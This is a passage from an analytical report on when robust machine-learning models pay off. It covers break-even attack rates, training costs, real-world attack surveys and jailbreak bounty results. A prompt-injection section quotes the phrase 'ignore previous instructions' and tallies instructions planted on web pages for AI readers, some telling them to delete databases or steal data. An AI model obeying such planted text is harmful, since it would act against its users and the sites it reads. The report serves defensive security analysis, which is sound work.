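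A difference of eight tasks could be luck, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the more productive tool mostly found rewordings of a few tricks, so the agent learned to resist those and little else. They chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them when the model had no protection, so the result does not mean that training on attacks made the agent worse than no training.

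They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack, and trained the agent to check that each action served the user's request. The retrained agent completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. The difference is about three tasks out of 97, too small to count as an improvement, but it suggests hardening an agent need not make it less useful. Persistent attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

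### Do the classifiers answer the cost objection?

Anthropic's results show that, for a narrow set of topics, a model can be protected against attackers without noticeably degrading it or multiplying its compute. Few people ask Claude about anything close to nerve agents, so a classifier can be strict about that subject without affecting most users. AI agents are harder to protect this way, because an attacker may want an agent to send an email or make a payment, which its owner also wants it to do. The objection that robustness reduces accuracy and requires more compute therefore still has much of its force for agents.

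Robustness is also harder to measure than refusals, because Anthropic can count refusals across a month of traffic but can only estimate robustness from the attacks that testers happen to find. In about 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one serious weakness. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average and, if discoveries occur at random, one or none about 12% of the time. The final system may well be more robust, but this test alone is weak evidence of it. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

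Part of the cost has moved from the deployer to the developer. Anthropic paid testers $95,000 in its first bounty programme, and it had to generate the training data and build several systems before it had one that used little compute. A company that uses Claude gets the result for roughly 1% extra compute. It could not easily build the same thing on top of someone else's model, because the probe needs the model's internal activations, which commercial providers generally do not expose. To cover a topic its provider does not, a company would have to run a separate classifier on all its traffic, with extra compute closer to the 2025 figure.

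## How often must attacks come before robustness pays?

Whether a robust model is worth its extra mistakes depends on how common attacks are and how much damage each one does. If an error caused by an attacker does as much damage as an ordinary error, attacks would have to make up about 12% of all inputs for the robust model to be worth using, based on average CIFAR-10 results. If it does 100 times as much damage, 0.14% is enough.

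### The break-even calculation

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* compares the expected cost per prediction of a standard and a robust model. Let *A* be the standard model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy gap and *p* the attack rate, which is the share of inputs that are adversarial. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and an error caused by an attacker costs *c*ₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds. They also assume that attacks have no effect on the robust model, which goes on making mistakes at its usual rate of 1 − *A* + *z*. The two models then cost the same when

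$$(1-p)(1-A)\,c_n + p\,c_a = (1-p)(1-A+z)\,c_n + p\,(1-A+z)\,c_a$$

The left side is the standard model. Collecting terms gives

$$p\,(A-z)\,c_a = (1-p)\,z\,c_n$$

Now the left side is the attack damage that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the damage from the ordinary mistakes it adds. If both kinds of error are equally damaging, the terms in *pz* cancel and the break-even condition becomes *pA* = *z*, meaning that the attack rate times the standard accuracy equals the accuracy gap.

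In the paper's example, the standard model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Out of 10,000 inputs, the standard model gets 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones and all 100 attacks wrong, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model that is 94.05% accurate on both kinds of input makes the same number of errors.

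The printed algebra contains two slips, both already in the 2023 version. The simplified equation has *c*ₙ where it should have *c*ₙ*z*, and the equation that adds training cost subtracts the robust model's attack losses instead of adding them. The results that Raff and colleagues state for equal costs are still correct, but they are wrong that a robust model helps most when the standard model is least accurate. In their own equation, the benefit at equal costs is proportional to *pA* − *z*, which grows with *A*.

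### Putting in measured robustness

Attacks do affect robust models. The average robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 87.5% of ordinary images right and 53.4% of attacked ones. If *R* stands for robust accuracy, the robust model prevents a share *R* of the attack damage rather than *A* − *z*, and the break-even condition becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{z/R}{c_a/c_n}$$

The left side is the number of attacks per ordinary input. On the right, *z*/*R* is the ordinary accuracy lost for each unit of protection gained, and *c*ₐ/*c*ₙ is the cost ratio. For CIFAR-10, *z* is 0.0759 and *R* is 0.5344, so *z*/*R* is 0.142. At equal costs, the break-even point is one attack for every seven ordinary inputs, or 12.4% of all inputs. If attacks had no effect on the robust model, the figure would be 8.0%.

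The same calculation for the other settings, using the gap to standard models of the same architecture, gives these break-even attack rates:

| Setting | Equal costs | Attack error costs 10 times as much | Attack error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.4% | 0.46% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 15.4% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35.2% | 5.2% | 0.54% |

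The break-even rate depends much more on the cost ratio than on the choice of benchmark. Raising the ratio from 1 to 100 lowers every break-even rate by a factor of at least 65, while the highest and lowest rates in any column differ by a factor of 8 to 12.

These numbers are illustrative because they rest on averages that include weak models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a gap of 1.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the baseline, so its break-even rate at equal costs is about 2% to 7%. The numbers also cover only attacks within the perturbation budget. If half of the attackers exceed it and the robust model stops none of them, *R* is effectively halved and the average CIFAR-10 break-even rate rises from 12.4% to 22%.

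Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, had already published the equal-cost rule with measured robustness. They advise against defending a classifier if the share of inputs that an attacker can alter is at most

$$\frac{\Delta_{acc}}{\Delta_{acc}+\Delta_{rob}}$$

where Δ*acc* is the clean accuracy lost and Δ*rob* is the robust accuracy gained. The threshold is about 17% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. For the "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues, it is about 10%, but only for a light version that repeats each batch twice. The version with eight repeats, which its inventors recommend, becomes the best choice only above about 30%.

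### Adding the cost of training

Training cost is a single payment, so it has to be spread over the predictions that the model makes before its replacement. If the extra cost is *D* and the model makes *N* predictions, the break-even rate is

$$p = \frac{z\,c_n + D/N}{R\,c_a + z\,c_n}$$

Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, an attack error costs $100 and the model is in use for one year. With the average CIFAR-10 figures, the break-even rates are:

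| Extra training cost | 10,000 predictions a day | 1 million predictions a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| $3,000 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| $800,000 | 0.55% | 0.15% |
| $9.9 million | 5.2% | 0.19% |

The $3,000 is roughly the price of a long academic training run on CIFAR-10. The two larger sums are the extra cost of making a $100,000 model robust with 9 and 100 times the compute. At 100 times, the multiple Raff and colleagues use, training cost determines whether robustness pays for a small service but hardly matters for a large one.

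The extra training cost matters more when each error costs less. If an ordinary error costs one cent and an attack error $1, the same $3,000 roughly doubles the break-even rate for the small service, to 0.30%. A firm that retrains every quarter pays the extra cost four times a year.

If all errors cost the same and attacks never harm the robust model, the training cost is worth paying when one error costs more than (*D*/*N*) / (*pA* − *z*). If the accuracy gap *z* is larger than *pA*, the divisor is negative and robust training can't recover its cost, however expensive errors are.

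### Which attacks are realistic?

Adversarial examples are only one way to attack a model. Raff and colleagues call them evasion attacks and consider two others. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data. In an inversion attack, someone uses the model's answers to reconstruct its training data or to copy the model itself. The grid below crosses these with black-box access, partial knowledge of the model (grey-box) and white-box access. Each cell has the attack rate they assume and their verdict:

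| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Near zero: unrealistic | Near zero: unrealistic | Near zero: impractical |
| Inversion or model theft | Low: solvable | Low: solvable | Near zero: impractical |
| Evasion | Low: realistic | Medium: realistic | Near zero: impractical |

"Solvable" means that good protections exist other than robust training. The main protection against inversion is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that the model's answers reveal very little about any one person's data. Stealing a whole model is often more work than building one. For example, to copy a translation service with over 100 languages, a thief would have to repeat the attack for about 5,000 language pairs.

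White-box attacks are called "impractical" because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. An intruder who can alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. A robust model might therefore be worth deploying only against evasion by attackers with limited knowledge. These attackers can still guess part of the design when a firm builds on a public network trained on ImageNet, as many do.

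The grid records the researchers' judgement about an average company, not measured attack rates. Its white-box column is the weakest part, because anyone who buys a product that contains a model has a copy to study. Cylance, an antivirus firm, sold a detector with a list of exceptions to prevent false alarms. People could extract the list and insert items from it into malicious files, which the detector then passed as harmless. Raff and colleagues accept that robust methods were among the few workable remedies in that case. They also set the risk to about zero wherever the attack rate is about zero, although even a very low rate can matter if the possible loss is extreme.

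### Cheaper protections

The protections that Raff and colleagues prefer mostly work by lowering *p*. A firm can guard against poisoning by attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, so that any later change fails a check. It can also keep a clean archive offline and put hidden marks in the working copy to help identify stolen data. It can guard against evasion by combining sign-up barriers, frequent retraining and random audits with hand-written rules that an attacker must also satisfy.

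The audits also give an upper bound on *p*. If auditors check 2,100 random predictions and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that the attack rate is below 0.14%, which is the break-even rate for CIFAR-10 at a cost ratio of 100. This works only if they can recognise an attack, and a wrong label on a photograph that looks normal may be the result of an attack or an ordinary mistake.

Knowing the customers can help with that. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation customer who deserves a closer look because they seem to live in France but send queries in many language pairs, none of which includes French.

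Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give another reason to consider defences outside the model. Attackers usually have to send many odd-looking queries to find a working adversarial example, and the researchers found that simple detection methods could stop existing attacks at this stage, though they caution that the methods may not suit every application. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, instead filter inputs or change the model.

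They also examine a published attack on software that flags improper access to patient records. One version requires the attacker, a nurse or doctor, to know roughly 30% of a week's 82,498 record accesses. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 that week.

Using cheap protections reduces the value of a robust model, and vice versa. Suppose a service makes a million predictions, 5,000 of them on attacks, and that an ordinary error costs $1 and a successful attack costs $100. With a standard model that fails on every attack, the service loses $500,000 to attacks. The average CIFAR-10 robust model would prevent $267,000 of that loss but add about $76,000 in ordinary errors, for a net gain of about $192,000.

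If the service first adds a sign-up check that turns away 80% of the attackers, the check alone saves $400,000, minus whatever it costs. The robust model would then prevent $53,000 of losses from the remaining 1,000 attacks, but its extra errors would still cost $76,000. The service would therefore lose $22,000 by deploying the robust model, instead of gaining $192,000 as it would without the check.

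The case for the check assumes that it costs little, which isn't true if many honest customers give up at the sign-up page. It also assumes that the check turns away the attackers who do the most damage. If the remaining 1,000 are the determined ones and each success costs $300, the robust model prevents $160,000 of damage and is again worth having. Raff and colleagues don't measure how much any of their protections lowers the attack rate, so a firm would have to find this out for itself.

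### Attackers respond to the defence

The break-even formula treats *p* as fixed, like the chance of hail. Samsinger and colleagues instead let the attacker decide. An attack is worth making if its success rate is higher than

$$\mu = \frac{O+F}{G+F}$$

where *O* is the cost of an attempt, *F* the penalty for failing and *G* the gain from succeeding. If an attempt costs $10, failure costs another $50 and success brings in $100, then μ is 40%. The average robust CIFAR-10 model fails on 47% of attacked images, so it would not put this attacker off. The best one fails on about 26%, and would.

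A robust model that deters attackers altogether is worth more than the formula implies, because it prevents all the damage rather than just a share *R*. With the average accuracy gap and equal costs, deterrence lowers the break-even rate moderately, from 12.4% to 7.1%.

Samsinger and colleagues think real attackers risk so little that μ is close to zero. Anyone who can attack then always does, whichever model the defender chooses, and the attack rate equals the share of inputs that attackers control. They suggest this share may be as low as 1%, well below their thresholds. If so, and if costs are equal, a firm should keep the standard model even though it knows attackers will come. It could also raise μ, for instance by making attempts more expensive or by supporting legal penalties.

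The same group extended this work in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). Merkle and colleagues found that when both attacker and defender face costs, cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant, such as those using only a few optimisation steps, can be worthwhile. They also found that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about its system. Secrecy can lower the attack rate, but it is a poor basis for estimating robust accuracy because an attacker may discover the hidden details.

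### When attacks fail, and when attackers try again

Attacks on standard models don't always succeed either. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks, but they still use a formula in which every attack succeeds. Suppose a standard CIFAR-10 model gets 67% of attacked images right. Even if the attacks had no effect on the robust model, it would get 87.5% right, only about 20 points more. The break-even rate at equal costs would then be 27%, more than twice the earlier figure, so correcting this assumption strengthens the argument against deploying robust models.

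Repeated attempts also weaken the case for robustness. Robust accuracy is an average over images, but a fraudster needs only one image that works. If each try independently has a 47% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five works is about 96%. The robust model then mainly delays the attacker. That delay has some value if the service notices failed attempts and blocks the account, so monitoring and robustness complement each other.

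### Who bears the loss?

A firm that uses the formula will naturally count only its own losses. Security economists often do the same. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016), for example, describes the loss in a widely used model of security spending as a loss "to the firm". But an attack may hurt other people more than it hurts the firm. If a successful attack causes 10 times the loss of an ordinary error when only the firm's losses are counted, and 100 times when everyone's are, the break-even rate on CIFAR-10 is 1.4% for the firm and 0.14% for society. At any attack rate between the two, the firm is better off with the standard model, even though the robust one would reduce total losses.

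Ordinary errors can harm people outside the firm too. When a face-recognition system wrongly rejects travellers, they lose time and the operator doesn't compensate them. Counting everyone's losses therefore favours robustness only if a larger share of the damage falls outside the firm for attacks than for ordinary errors.

### One number for all errors

A single *c*ₐ implies that every error an attacker can cause is equally bad. Often very few of these errors matter. An antivirus maker, for example, worries only about malicious programs being classified as harmless.

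*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) trains models to resist only the errors that matter. The developer fills in a table rating how harmful each possible confusion would be, such as a 4 read as a 9. Training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each confusion that an attacker might be able to cause, weighted by its rating. Confusions rated zero add no penalty, so the network doesn't give up accuracy to prevent them.

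They used a training method that can prove, for a given image, that no change within the budget causes a specified error. In this table, each arrow runs from a model trained against all errors to one trained against the listed errors only:

| Errors to prevent | Errors on ordinary images | Relevant images without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 3.39% → 3.00% | 10.08% → 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as 1 | 3.39% → 3.29% | 2.23% → 0.14% |
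| MNIST: any odd digit misread | 3.39% → 3.30% | 14.45% → 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: cat read as plane | 31.80% → 28.63% | 9.30% → 2.60% |
| CIFAR-10: anything else read as ship | 31.80% → 24.80% | 9.42% → 3.06% |

The targeted model was better on both measures in every row. Its smaller *z* and larger relevant *R* both lower the break-even attack rate. The gain is smaller when the list of errors is long, as with the odd digits, which account for half of all possible confusions.

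The cost of an error can also depend on its size. Zhang and Evans consider a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. They set the cost of each misreading to the square of the difference between the digits, so reading a 1 as a 9 costs 64 times as much as reading it as a 2. Training a model with these costs cut the average cost of possible attacks by more than half, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

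None of these models is ready for use. The best CIFAR-10 model in the table misclassifies a quarter of ordinary images, at a budget of only 2/255, and Zhang and Evans say that their method is limited to toy models. The principle is still useful to a deployer, because an accuracy gap measured for robustness against all errors may overstate the accuracy lost by protecting against only the few that someone would pay to cause.

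The same kind of error can have very different consequences from case to case. Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, therefore simulate many combinations of attack likelihood and damage, which gives a range of losses instead of a single expected loss. A firm that could not survive a bad year needs that range, because the break-even formula treats a certain loss of $1,000 the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million.

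### How much of the expected loss should a firm spend?

Security economists have studied a similar question for data breaches. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) considers a firm that can spend money to make a breach less likely, where each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

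In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a firm expects to lose $400,000, and spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, which saves $200,000. A second $100,000 would cut the chance to a third of its original level, saving only another $67,000. The best amount is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas linking spending to risk, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

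They also found that the most vulnerable data may not be the best place to spend. In one of the families, protecting very exposed information costs so much that the firm should spend nothing on it. A standard model that fails under every white-box attack is about as vulnerable as a system can be, but whether it is worth hardening still depends on how much loss the spending would prevent.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for formulas other than the ones they studied. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't always hold by constructing a formula that meets all their conditions and justifies spending up to 50%. Relaxing one technical condition raises the figure to nearly 100%. This happens when each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until the threat is gone, so there is little reason to stop spending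 partway.

The limit also assumes that the firm can adjust its spending in small steps, with no fixed costs, and that the loss would not be catastrophic. A firm choosing between a standard model and one particular robust model can't adjust its spending this way, so following the limit can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a million predictions include 2,000 attacks, and an ordinary error costs $1 while an error under attack costs $100. The expected attack loss is $200,000. The average CIFAR-10 robust model adds $76,000 in ordinary errors, which is 38% of that loss and just over the limit. But it prevents $107,000 of attack damage, so the firm still gains $31,000.

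Gordon and Loeb's reasoning about the next dollar becomes useful again when the developer can choose how robust to make the model. With Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 networks and the same 2,000 attacks, a model trained at the usual budget of 8/255 would cost the firm about $24,000 more than the standard model. One trained at 1/255 would save it about $21,000, because most of the accuracy loss comes from raising the budget further. Training at 2/255 would prevent another $16,000 of attack damage but add $20,000 in ordinary errors, so the firm should stop at 1/255.

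## How rare are attacks on deployed systems?

There are few documented attacks on deployed models that use methods from the research literature. Cruder attacks are common against spam filters, phishing detectors and other systems that stop criminals from making money. Nobody knows how often most other models are attacked, partly because a successful attack can look like an ordinary mistake.

Even people who develop robust training often accept that attacks are rare. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022), which proposes a way to make models robust with less compute, compares attacks to credit card fraud. The comparison supports both sides of the argument, since fraud is a small share of card payments but every card company has to deal with it constantly.

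### Eight supposedly real attacks

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff and colleagues looked for attacks that happened outside academia and that someone carried out with harmful intent. They started with the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They dropped cases with no independent account and cases where people fooled a system without using machine learning, then added some well-known papers that claim to be practical. That left eight cases, which they discount for up to six reasons:

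- The attacker had an easier way to achieve the same thing.
- The attack would not give a real attacker what they want.
- Protections outside machine learning would largely have stopped it.
- It took place in a purely academic setting, with curated data.
- Academics attacked a realistic or real system, but without malice.
- Outsiders reported the weakness to the company, and nobody has confirmed that criminals used it.

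| Case | What happened | Reasons for discounting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector | Outsiders got malicious files past it by adding harmless text | Reported by outsiders |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by sending it sentences | Academic; no malice; little to gain |
| Face-recognition company | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | Reported by outsiders |
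| Patterned hat | A printed patch stopped a system from recognising the wearer | Academic; little to gain; easier ways |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy of the filter and used it to find emails that got through | Little to gain; reported by outsiders |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals passed face checks with stolen photos and deepfakes | Other protections available |
| Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results | None |
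| Voice login | A specially made sound got the wrong speaker accepted | Academic; little to gain; other protections available |

Only the tax fraud, which brought in $77 million, is clearly a malicious attack on a deployed model. Raff and colleagues discount it because fingerprints or in-person registration would have made the fraud much harder. That is a good reason to choose a different defence, but it isn't evidence that attacks are rare. Adversarial training would probably not have helped much, because a deepfake is not a slightly altered picture of the right person.

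The review can't give an attack rate, because it doesn't count unpublished attacks or systems that nobody attacked. Its filter also removes incidents like that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist posts. This makes sense for a study of automated attacks, but an attack worked out by hand can cost a company just as much money.

Cylance is the case where Raff and his co-authors accept that robust models help. Adding text from the detector's list of exceptions was a rediscovery of the "good word" attack, in which spammers add innocent words to their emails. Researchers had described that attack by 2005. Antivirus firms sell to home users, so anyone could take the product apart and test files against it in private.

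Raff and colleagues note that Cylance's remedy reportedly included robust methods. These need not resemble adversarial training on images. Their paper cites one published defence, a monotonic classifier, in which adding content to a file can never make it look safer. The accuracy gaps measured on CIFAR-10 are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy an antivirus firm would lose by using such a defence.

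Across the eight cases, they found robust methods most useful when thieves have already stolen the data or the model, or when customers receive a copy of the model that they can reverse-engineer.

### What practitioners report

The main surveys of practitioners date from 2020 to 2022, before most companies had deployed language models. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their models. Raff and his co-authors report that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), Mink and co-authors interviewed 21 practitioners and found that many had little exposure to such attacks or to the tools for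 studying them.

These interviews are better evidence about preparedness than about frequency. An organisation that can't detect attacks will report none, however many it receives.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners directly whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions were mostly of something else:

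| What the respondent described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of training data | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security incident, such as hijacked computers | 4 |
| Too vague to classify, or no description | 9 |

So five respondents, or 3.6%, described an attack of the kind that researchers study, and even that may be an overcount. Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third was about job applicants gaming a recruitment system. One of the poisoning reports described staff who sabotaged data labelling because they feared that automation would replace them. Robust training against altered inputs would not have prevented that sabotage.

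The figure could also be too low. In answer to a later question, another respondent described users who tried different comments to learn what triggered a spam filter, then shared what they learned. This is effectively a black-box evasion attack, but it is not among the five.

How Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents adds to the uncertainty. They began with their own contacts and then approached members of online groups, including one for users of an adversarial robustness software library, so people who already cared about the subject were more likely to take part. Nine others looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little or thought it irrelevant to their work, and one declined over confidentiality. Even in a random sample of this size, five cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%.

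About half of respondents rated the chance of an attack in the next year as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that low concern may be justified, because companies give outsiders little access to their models. Eleven of the 139 respondents thought evasion irrelevant to them for the same reason, saying that an attacker couldn't reach the data their model receives.

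A less comforting explanation is that people who build models don't know much about attacks. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference, and found that those with a security background worried more about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. A survey of 12 people is very weak evidence, and we would see the same result if security specialists exaggerate the danger.

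### Real attackers use simple tricks

Company records are more informative than opinions, but few outsiders see them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) got access to some for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

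They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most common targets, and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it was unsure about them. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

The attackers used simple tricks, such as restyling the company's name (25 of the 100 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20). Some removed the logo or misspelled words such as "password". None of these tricks requires a model's gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't rule out that attackers used gradient methods, since the only way to be certain would be to ask them.

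At this rate the full queue would contain about 200 such pages, or at most 0.1% of everything the detector analysed that month. But the sample leaves out the attacks that worked best, because analysts would not have seen any page that the detector wrongly classified as safe with high confidence.

A contest run by security companies showed that people can evade phishing detectors without specialised methods. Entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past all seven. The winners, two scientists at the security firm Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors by sending them many queries, but they switched to editing the pages' code by hand and needed only 320 queries. A person working alone completed the task in 12 days.

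At Facebook, an attacker who wants to post spam must get past four layers of defence. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it, so they can't easily improve an adversarial example by trial and error.

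Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security firm Sophos, similarly argued that computing an adversarial example takes little effort, but building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common signature is expensive. He also asked why a firm should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get through.

There were many attackers in these cases, but they rarely needed the attacks that adversarial training is designed to stop, so the cases support a narrower claim than "attacks are rare". A cropped logo changes many pixels by far more than 8/255 of the brightness range, so a model trained to resist changes up to that size might do no better against it than a standard model.

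### Prompt injection

Experts worry more about attacks on language models than the number of recorded incidents would suggest. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of the top ten risks to applications that use language models. But Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

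The two can coexist because practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for a quarter. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, the incident data came from public vulnerability databases. These contained 7,714 relevant entries, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to prevent prompt injection that few clean examples reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to count the attempts that defences blocked. Invicti goes too far in concluding that low counts mean the defences are working.

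Vulnerability databases are also a poor way to count attacks. They mainly record weaknesses that someone has reported, whether or not an attacker ever used them. If a customer tricks one shop's chatbot into offering a refund, the databases may not record it.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, instead looked for the attacks themselves. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

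The researchers found 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (roughly, websites). They searched 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts, so about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts had one. The paper's headline figure of 15,300 instructions includes some they found with two other search services, so it shouldn't be divided by 1.2 billion.

Many of the instructions are not attacks in the usual sense. This table covers the larger collection, and one instruction can have several purposes:

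| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of the disruption probably comes from site operators who don't want AI systems to collect their pages. Site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions found in the crawl. Of the 8,894 disruptive instructions in the table, 157 were for the AI to run harmful commands, such as one to delete a database.

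The instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models followed them 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. Some of the instructions failed only because the page was too long for the model to process. The tests didn't include agents that can send emails or make payments, for which following even one instruction could do far more harm.

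Google also searched Common Crawl and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and efforts to keep AI systems away, with few attempts to steal data and little sophistication. It published no total but reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Eight pages in a million is a lower bound on how common the instructions are. The search would miss instructions in unfamiliar wording, in most languages other than English, or on pages behind a login. A site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send ordinary crawlers a clean page.

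How often a particular agent meets an attack also depends on how many pages it reads and which ones. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would meet one of these instructions about every four months, while a company's agents reading 100 million random pages a day would meet about 800 a day. Real agents don't read at random, and rates vary by site. The 10,000 most popular sites had lower rates than the rest, but job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among popular ones. An attacker can also email an agent directly, whatever pages it reads.

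### What low counts leave out

A small percentage can be misleading. In ordinary software, for example, attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, but a single exploited flaw may affect every customer who runs the program.

Few people would conclude from the exploited share that software firms can stop fixing flaws. But a fix usually leaves the rest of the program working as before, while a robust model makes extra mistakes every day. The exploited share also can't be compared with the attack rate in the break-even formula, because it is a share of known flaws and the attack rate is a share of inputs.

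Surveys have a similar problem because they count organisations. Suppose a service classifies 10,000 images a day, and an attack costs it 100 times as much as an ordinary error. Using the average CIFAR-10 figures, a robust model lowers the total cost of errors if attacks make up more than 0.14% of images, which is 14 a day or about 5,100 a year. A firm that noticed five attacks last year would be far below that level unless it missed about 999 of every 1,000 attacks.

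For a typical firm, this favours the argument against robust models, because thousands of expensive errors a year would be hard to overlook even if nobody recognised them as attacks. But attackers could still be targeting a few firms constantly, even if the average is low. Of the 24 people who reported a circumvention of any kind to Grosse and colleagues, eight had seen more than four.

Attacks are easiest to miss when the damage is small, delayed or falls on someone else. If a fraudster gets one bad loan approved, the bank may record it as an ordinary default. A company that does discover an attack may keep it quiet to protect its reputation or to avoid helping imitators. Both problems make the published count too low, but nobody has measured by how much.

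### Where attackers are the normal case

Spam, fraud and malware filters exist because of adversaries. Everyone who makes a phishing page wants it to get through, and they differ only in how much effort they put into deceiving the model. Raff and colleagues accept that banks face attacks continuously because the rewards are high. In the survey of 139 practitioners, the 15 who worked in IT security rated evasion as significantly more relevant than the others did.

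Clean and robust accuracy are also harder to separate here than in image classification. The phishing detector sends doubtful pages to analysts, whose decisions help retrain it, so recent attacks become part of its ordinary training data. A standard model updated this way already has some protection against the attacks it receives, without the accuracy loss of training for robustness to every change within a perturbation budget.

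Such a firm can take a sample of the fraud or malware that got past its filter and test whether a robust version would have caught it, which is better than relying on published attack rates. If most of the sample consists of cropped logos and stolen accounts, a robust model will add errors and stop few attackers, even if attacks are common. If it consists of files padded with harmless text, as in the Cylance case, a model that resists that change may be worth having.

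## Do rare disasters or future attackers change the answer?

Past attacks are a poor guide if the main danger is a single catastrophic attack or future attackers. A severe enough attack can justify deploying a robust model even if such attacks are extremely rare, but only if the model's extra mistakes don't also cause disasters. Expecting more attacks later is usually a reason to prepare a robust model now rather than deploy one. The main exception is a model whose judgements are used to train another AI system, because that training is itself a search for the model's mistakes.

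### One attack in a million inputs

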